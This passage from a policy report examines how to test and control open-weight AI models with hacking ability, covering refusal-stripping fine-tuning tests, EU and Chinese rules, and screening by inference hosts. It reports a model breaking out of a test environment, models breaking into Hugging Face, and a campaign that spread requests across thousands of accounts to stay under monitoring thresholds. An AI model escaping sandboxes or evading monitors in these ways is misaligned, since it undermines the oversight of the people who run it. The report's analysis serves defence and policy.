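The assumption behind the test was realistic, since hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They object that OpenAI used its own framework, with no outside oversight, and compared the model with a baseline that changes as other developers release models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Under OpenAI's method, those releases would have made the next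 model look less dangerous by comparison, even if nobody had examined them.

OpenAI's results do not show whether the open-weight models of 2026 would pass, but its method is still the best available starting point. It goes further than the government tests of GLM-5.2, which left the model's refusals in place. OpenAI could measure only what its own staff achieved with the training methods and software of August 2025, and people can keep improving a published model for years. No tester can remove this limit, so the result needs a margin of safety.

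Tse and colleagues suggest considering four things when setting that margin: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A developer has some control over the first two if it serves a closed model but none once the weights are public, so the tester should then assume a capable attacker on an unmonitored machine. The framework also distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. Testing would start at a lower level of capability for open releases.

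To run such tests, CAISI or the NSA would need enough computing power to retrain a model as large as Kimi K3, and staff who know how to do it well. Thirty days may be enough to measure a finished model's capabilities but would leave little time for a serious attempt to make it more dangerous. The developer could do the fine-tuning beforehand and give the altered versions to the government, but officials would then have to check that the developer had made a serious attempt.

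### What could let a model pass

If refusals don't count in the test, a model can pass only if the developer keeps dangerous skills out of the weights or defenders are ready for them. Filtering the training data is the most developed way to keep skills out. It suits biology better than hacking because much of the dangerous biological knowledge is in a specialised literature that a developer can identify and leave out. Hacking draws on what any good programmer needs to know, such as how a program uses memory and what happens when it receives unexpected input. A filter broad enough to remove this knowledge would also make the model bad at writing and repairing software.

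Hacking skill is probably also easier to restore than biological skill, because a computer can automatically test whether a model's exploits work and use the results to train it further. Somebody trying to restore biological skill would often need a laboratory to check the model's answers.

Amodei mentions research by the company AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Modular training aims to confine one kind of knowledge to a separate part of the network. A developer could then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the full model for vetted customers, without paying to train two models. For hacking, however, this approach has the same difficulty as filtering, because the skill may not be separable from ordinary programming. A worst-case test would also have to measure how much fine-tuning it took to restore what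 the developer had removed.

A model that fails a test might also pass later without being changed, because publishing it adds less danger once defenders have used stronger closed models to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, proposes an arrangement that could make use of this. American labs would get antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Still, unlike a purely restrictive rule, its plan gives developers a reason to build models that can pass.

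### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that access to a model should depend on how safe it proves in testing, with options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a programme like UK Biobank's, which gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

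The programme for approved researchers is the riskiest part of the scheme, because a single leak can make a model public. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks about a week later. That model was not dangerous enough for the leak to matter much. A sandbox avoids the problem, but it is closer to a hosted service than to an open release, and a company that must keep evidence of an intrusion on its own machines could not use a sandbox.

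In cybersecurity, defenders need early access more than academic researchers do. Mishcon de Reya observes that commercial models regularly refuse authorised work, such as reproducing an exploit on a system the tester has permission to attack. Security teams now get round this by running open-weight models locally. The firm would prefer tiered access, with users held accountable, over a choice between unrestricted local models and heavily restricted hosted ones. Such a scheme would have to admit small security teams as well as large firms with compliance staff.

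### What European law already requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to test the most capable open-weight models. It exempts models with free and open-source licences from some documentation duties, but not general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US Diffusion Rule. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including through adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

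The developer carries out the evaluation itself and does not need approval before release. Adversarial testing could include the kind of malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI tried, but the Act does not specifically require it. The duties also apply to foreign companies that place their models on the European market. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can be effective against a hosted service, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

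A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its signatories promise suitable safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025), but a developer can do little to keep that promise after publishing weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code recognises that open models are hard to monitor and encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models. This advice is sensible, but it makes testing before release more important, and European law leaves that testing to the developer.

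### Delay, cost and developers abroad

In August, David Sacks dismissed the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driving licences in many American states. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks also accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

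A deadline partly addresses the complaint about queues. The American AI Security Act limits the review to 60 days and lets the developer release the model if the government hasn't finished by then. If only American companies had to wait, 60 days would still use up about 30% to 50% of the four-to-seven-month lead in cyber capability that AISI measured in July. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a company could keep using the model internally and run the government's tests alongside its own.

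On competition, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though restaurants have to follow many regulations that large chains can meet more easily. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring for a small team that reaches the frontier with an open model, because the team would have to pay for an expensive worst-case test of a product it gives away. Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about the cost of Anthropic's proposals. The government could remove much of this cost by doing the fine-tuning at public expense.

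*No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* raises a different objection. Its author, Dean Ball, doubts that a single licensing body could understand every risk of such a general technology, and thinks a licensing system would concentrate too much power. This is a good argument against licensing AI as a whole, but a weaker one against testing for a few dangerous capabilities. Ball also thinks that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work among private verifiers licensed by the government, and each very large developer would have to hire one, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The verifiers would continually assess how a company manages its risks, so they would not replace a test of each open model before release.

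Congress may become more receptive to such rules in 2027, when Democrats take control. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself.

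Sacks's point about China is the hardest to answer, and Amodei largely accepts it, writing that testing would be effective only if it were global and even the Chinese Communist Party took part. Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but those rules don't limit hacking.

Other governments can set conditions for companies that want to do business in their countries. Australia announced in November that it would require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluations, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports. This gives Australia some power over companies that sell services to Australians. But a developer in Beijing with no business in Australia can publish weights that Australians download. Governments could still regulate the companies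 that host the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes requiring inference providers, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control.

Amodei thinks China might cooperate on testing because it has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, because a pandemic could spread to the country that started it, whereas a government can aim hacking tools at its rivals. The group behind the ARTEX campaign in October had links to China. But criminals can also use Chinese open-weight models against Chinese companies and public services, so China has some reason to test these models before release even without an agreement with the United States.

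## China's draft export ban and the weights Chinese developers held back

Unlike American law, Chinese law can make Moonshot or Z.AI submit a model for testing. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban exports of AI technology for cyberattacks and to require licences to export the country's most advanced models. By November several Chinese companies had released models that were less capable at hacking, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its flagship model. The draft itself would do little to stop open releases, because most would get a licence automatically.

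### From a July meeting to an October draft

Reuters reported on 7 July that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials considered making stealing or leaking model technology a national security offence. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) sees the talks as a sign of growing concern about hacking ability, a month after Washington's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

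On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China (2026) notes that he also warned about the pace of AI in the same speech. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes his encouragement as unconditional, which seems too strong. The same article reports that the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that China's standards body began drafting rules for releasing open models.

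China's commerce and science ministries published the draft on 16 October in Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports that China has kept since 2001. The Foreign Trade Law lets the Ministry of Commerce maintain it with other departments. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Of the 23 AI entries, six are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

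The public could comment until 15 November. No final version was known in early December, so the bans and licences were still proposals. But one rule took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue replaces it, companies must register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

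### What China would ban and what it would license

The proposed export bans include technology for AI-assisted network attacks and for using AI to generate and vary malicious code. The ministry says such technology could be used to attack critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get round national defences, according to answers reproduced in full in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It mentions "non-state actors" as possible users, in the translation by Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which defenders also need, would require a licence instead.

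This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can become good at writing exploits because it has become good at programming, as Mythos Preview did. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the category may depend on whether a developer designed a system specifically or mainly for a sensitive use. On that reading, the ban could cover a purpose-built attack harness but miss the language model connected to it. If capability alone were enough, the ban could cover almost any strong coding model. Whether it applies to models like Kimi K3 will depend on the final wording.

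A separate entry covers the core technology of leading models, including weights, source code, architecture and training methods. Exporting it would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

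According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four had more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A parameter threshold covers models that use only a small part of their network for each task, whose training computation understates their ability. But a developer can avoid it by building a slightly smaller model.

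Neither number measures hacking skill. GLM-5.3 is well below the two-trillion threshold, yet Z.AI considered it dangerous enough to delay publishing the weights. It could still need a licence under the top-ten test, which also covers specialised abilities, safety and usage. That test is flexible, but its results are hard to predict because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and existing rankings often disagree.

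The draft would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", which regulators define broadly as information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. A company could therefore need permission to send a model abroad even if the data never left China. The draft exempts important data that anyone can lawfully obtain and, with further conditions, models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data.

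### Whether publishing weights is an export

The ministry considers restricted technology exported when it moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who queries a model through an API receives answers but no weights, so the ministry does not count this as an export. Publishing the weights counts as an export, although the licence would be automatic. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model.

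| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New publication of weights | Export with an automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
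| Weights delivered privately to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |

This is nearly the opposite of Lutnick's approach in June, which targeted foreign use of a hosted model. The Chinese approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of an export, and it still lets the developer watch for abuse.

The draft's treatment of weights is much odder as a security measure. A company would need an ordinary licence to send a model to one foreign bank, but would get permission almost as soon as it applied to release the same model to everyone, including criminals. These rules make more sense if the government wants to spread Chinese models while keeping track of private transfers of technology. Their effect on cybersecurity depends almost entirely on the entries for prohibited technology. Licences exist only for restricted technology, so a prohibited model presumably could not use the automatic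 route.

The interim registration has not stopped open releases. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reports that MiniMax's shares rose nearly 17% the next day. The broadcaster had an interest in calming investors. Registration does not involve testing a model for hacking ability.

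### Four models and what their developers changed

Most of what is known about the developers' response comes from a November report by Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson, who write that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. They cite no outside test of these models, so it is hard to judge how much the offensive abilities were reduced or whether fine-tuning would restore them.

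Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, so nobody can download the full version. This is the easiest change for outsiders to check. Alibaba keeps control of the model, but companies that would have run it on their own machines cannot. Withholding the weights does not by itself show that the hosted model refuses dangerous requests.

Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models were approaching a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Ding and Anderson don't explain how Tencent removed the functions. The reduction should last longer if Tencent filtered the training data than if it only trained Hy4 to refuse. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, recommends filtering as a good but imperfect balance between cost and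 effect.

Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI and CAISI had already tested Kimi K3, so running the same exploit and network tests on K3.1 Pro would show roughly how much cyber capability Moonshot had removed. Repeating them after hostile fine-tuning would show how easily an attacker could restore it. Even a lasting reduction would have a limited effect, since attackers can still use the original Kimi K3.

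Z.AI took a different approach with GLM-5.3, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August. Ding and Anderson report no reduction in the model's skills, and the benchmark scores Z.AI announced came from its own tests. The warnings may have led to useful repairs, but organisations had only two weeks to make them, and Z.AI could warn only about the flaws it had found.

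### Misuse, state control and money

Fear of misuse was probably a real motive. The ministry describes specific attacks, and there was more reason to worry as the year went on. CrowdStrike traced the October intrusions to a DeepSeek model, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

But misuse cannot explain the whole draft, which also covers solar panel production and chip design. China has long used the catalogue to protect technologies that other countries need. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a defence of the draft in the state newspaper Global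 Times, is mostly about economic and technological interests. It criticises American investment rules for pushing Chinese companies to move abroad, citing an AI video company that moved its whole team to the United States.

The registration rules address that complaint because they apply when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the rules to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Beijing forced the companies to reverse the deal after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence.

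Trade policy may also have played a part. Wendy Cutler, a trade expert, says in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that the draft gives Beijing more control over the level and destination of exports during a fragile truce with Washington. In the same article, Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, cautions that an export control is usually not a ban.

Developers also have commercial reasons to close their models. Alibaba has used free Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, as Sharma explains, and that business now helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Once customers depend on the cloud, Alibaba has less need to give away its best model. It also plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which few customers could run themselves. Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves* points to software companies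 such as Elastic and MongoDB, which tightened their licences after open releases made their products popular. Open models can still bring in revenue, though. Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3.

The developers probably had different motives. Commercial interest best explains why Alibaba withheld the weights, because the draft would have let it publish them with an automatic licence. But Alibaba had attended the July talks and may have expected stricter rules or received private advice. Caution about misuse or regulators better explains why Tencent removed hacking skills from Hy4, since doing so did not create a service that customers had to pay for. The draft cannot have caused Z.AI's review, which came two months earlier, but the July talks might have.

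This mixture of motives also makes the draft easier to reconcile with Xi's speech. The government can encourage open models while requiring developers to ask permission, and it can change its decision later. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models, although it is not doing so.

### Countries that build on Chinese models

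That power matters to governments that chose open models to gain independence. The CNAS analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* presents the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for open-weight models and considers what it means for AI sovereignty. An index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China roughly indicates how many countries are exposed. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the people behind the index, it covers 50 language model projects, 40 of which disclose how they are being built. Nineteen of those build on an existing open-weight model, and four more combine this with training from scratch. At most 23 of the disclosed projects therefore rely on Chinese models, since some of the base models are American or European.

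Rich countries rely on Chinese models as well. Rakuten AI 3.0 turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. It was Japan's largest model when it was released in March, and a government programme had supported it. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Qwen. Both teams can keep retraining the weights they have, but they can't produce the next DeepSeek or Qwen from them because they lack the original training data and methods. Their models would gradually fall behind unless the teams switched to another base model.

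Sharma notes that developers of the main regional models in South-East Asia deliberately build on a mix of American and Chinese base models, which makes it easier to change supplier. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) expects Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen to face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use.

If Chinese developers followed Alibaba and offered their best models only as services, the draft would still let foreigners use them. But a ministry or hospital that had chosen an open model to keep its data at home would have to send that data to the developer, accept an older model or find another supplier. The Ministry of Commerce also promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Access to the best Chinese models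 could eventually depend partly on diplomatic relations with Beijing.

### The limits of Beijing's control

Beijing, unlike Washington, can restrict a Chinese developer's model while the company still holds the only copy. Companies began to change their releases before any ban was in force. The draft does not cover weights that have already been published, which is realistic because no licence rule could retrieve GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 from the people who have downloaded them. The draft may even speed up some releases because, as ChinaTalk points out, developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

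An export rule also would not restrict users inside China. If the China-linked group behind the October ARTEX campaign works from China, a domestic developer could supply it with a model without exporting anything. The draft would not prevent an American or French company from publishing an equally capable model either. A Chinese ban could delay foreign criminals' access to the next generation of open-weight hacking tools if the final text covers general-purpose models and developers in other countries show similar restraint.

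## Controls at the inference layer

Many users of an open-weight model like Kimi K3 never download it. They send requests to an inference provider, or host, which can restore much of the protection lost when a developer publishes weights. Companies that serve closed models already screen their customers. Their practice gives a fair idea of what a law could require of hosts and how often the measures would block legitimate users.

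### From registration to incident report

A host can first stop an attacker when a customer registers. An email address and a payment card reveal little about who controls an account, while a passport or company records tie it to someone the police can find. Strict checks on everybody would burden millions of harmless users, so OpenAI varies the checks by model. Under the plan in its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), customers who want models that are better at hacking, or that refuse less, must prove their identity, sign legal statements, meet basic security standards and report abuse. To screen for attackers, a host would need to know only who is responsible for an account, and not every user's nationality, which Khawam notes Anthropic could not verify in June.

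The host then screens each request with a classifier and can refuse it or examine it more closely. Screening the answers as well catches harm that wasn't apparent from the request, such as a working exploit produced in reply to an innocent-sounding question about a program.

A single request often reveals little, so the host also has to monitor accounts over time. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity on an account passes certain thresholds, according to its developer guide *Cybersecurity checks*. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask for access back before the seven-day suspension ends.

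Many of OpenAI's customers are companies whose applications have thousands of users. These companies can attach a unique identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI suspend one person after warnings and a human review. If a company has not done this, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. This gives companies a strong reason to identify each user separately, and a provider that hosts open-weight models could adopt the same rule without knowing users' names.

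Investigating an account also requires records of its activity. Some organisations have an agreement with OpenAI that it will not retain their data, so OpenAI adds blocks on their individual requests, which can cut off an answer partway through. For other customers, OpenAI can also compare past activity with intelligence about known attackers, and respond by reducing an account's quota, requiring a new login or removing access.

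The last duty is to report incidents to the authorities and other hosts. OpenAI's plan notes that attackers already use several models, accounts and platforms at once. Reporting matters even more for open-weight models, because a customer banned by one host can find the same model at another.

A campaign against OpenAI in July shows why a host cannot rely on monitoring each account separately. The operators sought the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models to train another model, which is distillation rather than hacking. On 24 and 25 July they sent 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). That is about four requests per account, too few to trigger any threshold that allows for ordinary users' mistakes. OpenAI later linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign and ended it on 28 July,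 four weeks after it began on a small scale. An intrusion is harder to spread across accounts because each step depends on the result of the previous one, but a host would still need to look for links between accounts.

### Access for vetted defenders

Screening inevitably stops some legitimate security work. To reduce this problem, OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which approved defenders meet fewer refusals when they search for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or test patches. OpenAI still blocks them from using its models to steal passwords, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. In April 2026 it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

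Permission therefore depends partly on who owns the target, which the text of a request does not reliably show. Vetting helps because a verified security company could lose its reputation and contracts if it lies, but vetting also makes the company's account worth stealing. Since June, individual members who use the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins.

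OpenAI now divides this access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers a broad range of defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers specialised work such as penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Approval for Blue applies only to a particular person or service, on a particular project, using a particular model. Red requires a separate application. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to selected Red customers. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Customers must specify the network addresses they will connect from, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to use the model.

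A small hospital or water company may have no staff who could use such a model, even if OpenAI approved them for access. OpenAI tries to help these organisations through security companies, which run the model and give their clients the findings. It named 16 partners in August, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. According to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026), the safeguards vary from job to job, so the contract determines whether a client gets detailed logs or human supervision. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Public bodies outside the United States have access too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

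Some researchers still find the programme too restrictive. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If hosts of open-weight models had to install similar filters, researchers without approval would lose access to those hosted models too, and would have to run their own as Hugging Face did in July. A law that requires hosts to screen security work should therefore also require them to admit vetted defenders. Hosts could recognise one another's approvals so that small security firms would not have to apply to each host separately.

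### Why most alarms would be false

Fable's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that rate does not measure how well it blocks other attacks or how often it stops harmless requests. OpenAI publishes no error rate in its guide. It expects its cyber safeguards to affect only "a small portion of traffic" and says they may occasionally flag legitimate work.

A filter that wrongly flags a small share of harmless requests can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 (one in 10,000) are malicious. If its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise 950 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day.

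The probability that a flagged request is malicious is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Here that probability is 0.94%, so more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If each alarm took two minutes to review, the host would need about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days.

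Catching more attacks would hardly change this. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would add 40 true alarms a day, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90,000 false ones.

The host could instead send every flagged request to a second check and act only if that check flags it too. If the second check had the same error rates as the first filter and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 95% of the 950 true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 900 true and 1,000 false alarms would remain, which eight reviewers could handle. But the host would miss nearly 100 malicious requests a day instead of 50.

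Real checks make correlated mistakes, because both are likely to misclassify the same difficult material, such as exploit code that a security team is using with permission. If a tenth of the first filter's false alarms are of this kind and the second check wrongly confirms half of those, the two checks together would produce almost 6,000 false alarms a day, most of them from people doing security work.

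| Hypothetical set-up | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent checks | About 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| Two checks that share some mistakes | About 900 | About 5,900 | 13% |

The last row keeps the same number of true alarms for simplicity. In practice the number might be a little higher, because a request malicious enough to trigger one check will often trigger the other.

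Counting alarms by account works much better than judging each request alone. A customer who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would trigger about ten alarms, while an attacker who sent 1,000 malicious ones would trigger about 950, so a threshold of 100 alarms would easily separate them. It would not separate the attacker from a penetration tester, whose requests look much the same, but identity checks would let the host leave a verified tester alone and suspend an anonymous account with the same pattern. An attacker working at Vapor Panda's pace might reach the threshold within minutes if it used a single account.

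### A filter that any host can install

Hosts of open-weight models can use existing classifiers instead of building their own. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for classifying content, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone may use and modify for free (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). An ordinary classifier learns what to flag from thousands of labelled examples, so changing what it flags means training it again. The operator of gpt-oss-safeguard instead writes a policy in plain language and gives the model both the policy and the text to be judged. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, then returns its decision and reasoning.

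This suits hosts because the filter works on text from any model. A company that serves Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and dozens of altered versions could use the same filter for all of them and rewrite its policy the day a new kind of attack appears. A host's customers cannot switch the filter off, unlike people who run the model themselves.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the filter, and that the filter's reasoning takes time and computing power. Its own services therefore use small, fast classifiers to find relevant content in fields such as biology, and a similar reasoning model then reviews that content. The review sometimes happens while the customer is already reading the answer, which avoids a delay but may let the first harmful answer through. This could be an acceptable compromise for hacking, because an intrusion normally takes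 many answers and the host could stop the rest.

It is less clear how well gpt-oss-safeguard can recognise a skilled attack. OpenAI tested it on the company's own policies, an older set of moderation examples and a collection of toxic chatbot conversations, but reported no separate result for cybersecurity. The filter is much older than the models it would have to monitor. It might recognise a request to steal passwords but miss a subtle step in an exploit that Kimi K3 could write. A government institute such as AISI could test filters on realistic security work and publish how often they miss attacks and how often they flag legitimate requests. This would also give legislators a standard to require.

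The extra computing is manageable if hosts use the more intensive second check sparingly. For some recent launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total computing to safety reasoning. At that level, a host would need about 19% more computing power to serve the same customers. But in the hypothetical above, the second check would examine only about 1% of requests.

The Manhattan Institute observes that Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks can all offer the same open-weight models, and that competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. A host that screened voluntarily could therefore lose customers to one that did not, even if screening added only a modest cost. Requiring hosts to screen would remove that disadvantage among those covered by the requirement.

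Small hosts would struggle more with staffing than with computing. A host with 100,000 requests a day and the same error rates would have about 1,000 alarms after one filter and 19 after two independent checks. Someone could review 19 alarms in well under an hour, but the host would need a reviewer who understands exploit code and is available at night. Shared review services could supply such reviewers, provided that they protected customers' data.

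### What would bind a host

OpenAI published a blueprint on 21 October 2026 that calls on governments to legally require inference providers to secure the systems they control. It defines inference providers as services that "host and run AI models". This covers a company that serves Kimi K3, because the definition applies regardless of who developed a model or whether its weights are public. The blueprint proposes the same duty for frontier developers, organisations that serve AI applications to the public, and users.

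A general duty to secure a system, however, does not require a host to screen its customers. OpenAI links its proposals to its own models' break-in at Hugging Face, and better isolation and monitoring could prevent a repeat. But a host with secure servers could still sell an attacker the use of a model. A law meant to prevent that would have to specify the customer checks, screening, suspensions and reports it requires.

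OpenAI justifies its proposals by pointing to what it calls a defender's window, a limited period before advanced hacking ability becomes widely available. Rules for hosts could extend this period by delaying attackers who cannot run a large model themselves. They would also raise costs for companies that compete with OpenAI by selling cheap access to open-weight models. OpenAI already bears similar costs, so equal duties would be fair, but it has a commercial interest in how demanding they are.

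Making hosts liable for attacks, as the White House considered in 2025, could lead to the same measures without a detailed list. If victims of an intrusion could sue the host that served the attacker, the host would weigh the cost of each precaution against the damages it might avoid. Its insurer would do the same and might refuse cover unless the host checked customers and used a filter.

Strict liability could amount to a ban on hosting. Under a negligence standard, however, a host could protect itself by taking reasonable precautions, and a court could look to OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices to decide what was reasonable.

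Liability on its own would also create two bad incentives. A host might prefer not to keep logs, because they could become evidence against it. It would also tend to refuse too many requests, because it would be liable for an attack it missed but not for the harm caused by blocking a hospital from investigating one. Legislators could counter both by protecting a host from lawsuits if it met a published standard for keeping records, handling appeals and giving defenders access.

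Developers can also bind hosts by contract. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which Moonshot could make conditional on screening and incident reports. OpenAI has a comparable rule for its closed models. Infobae reports that since 20 November, services that pass customers' requests directly to these models have needed OpenAI's prior authorisation, while applications that use a model for a function of their own have not.

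A licence can bind a host in a country that has no law on the subject, which is an advantage over national rules. But someone has to enforce the licence, and a developer that earns money from its hosts may not want to lose one by enforcing it strictly. Moonshot's clause exempts small hosts, which attackers may be most likely to use. Z.AI cannot add conditions to the copies of GLM-5.2 already released under the MIT licence.

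### Attackers who avoid the host

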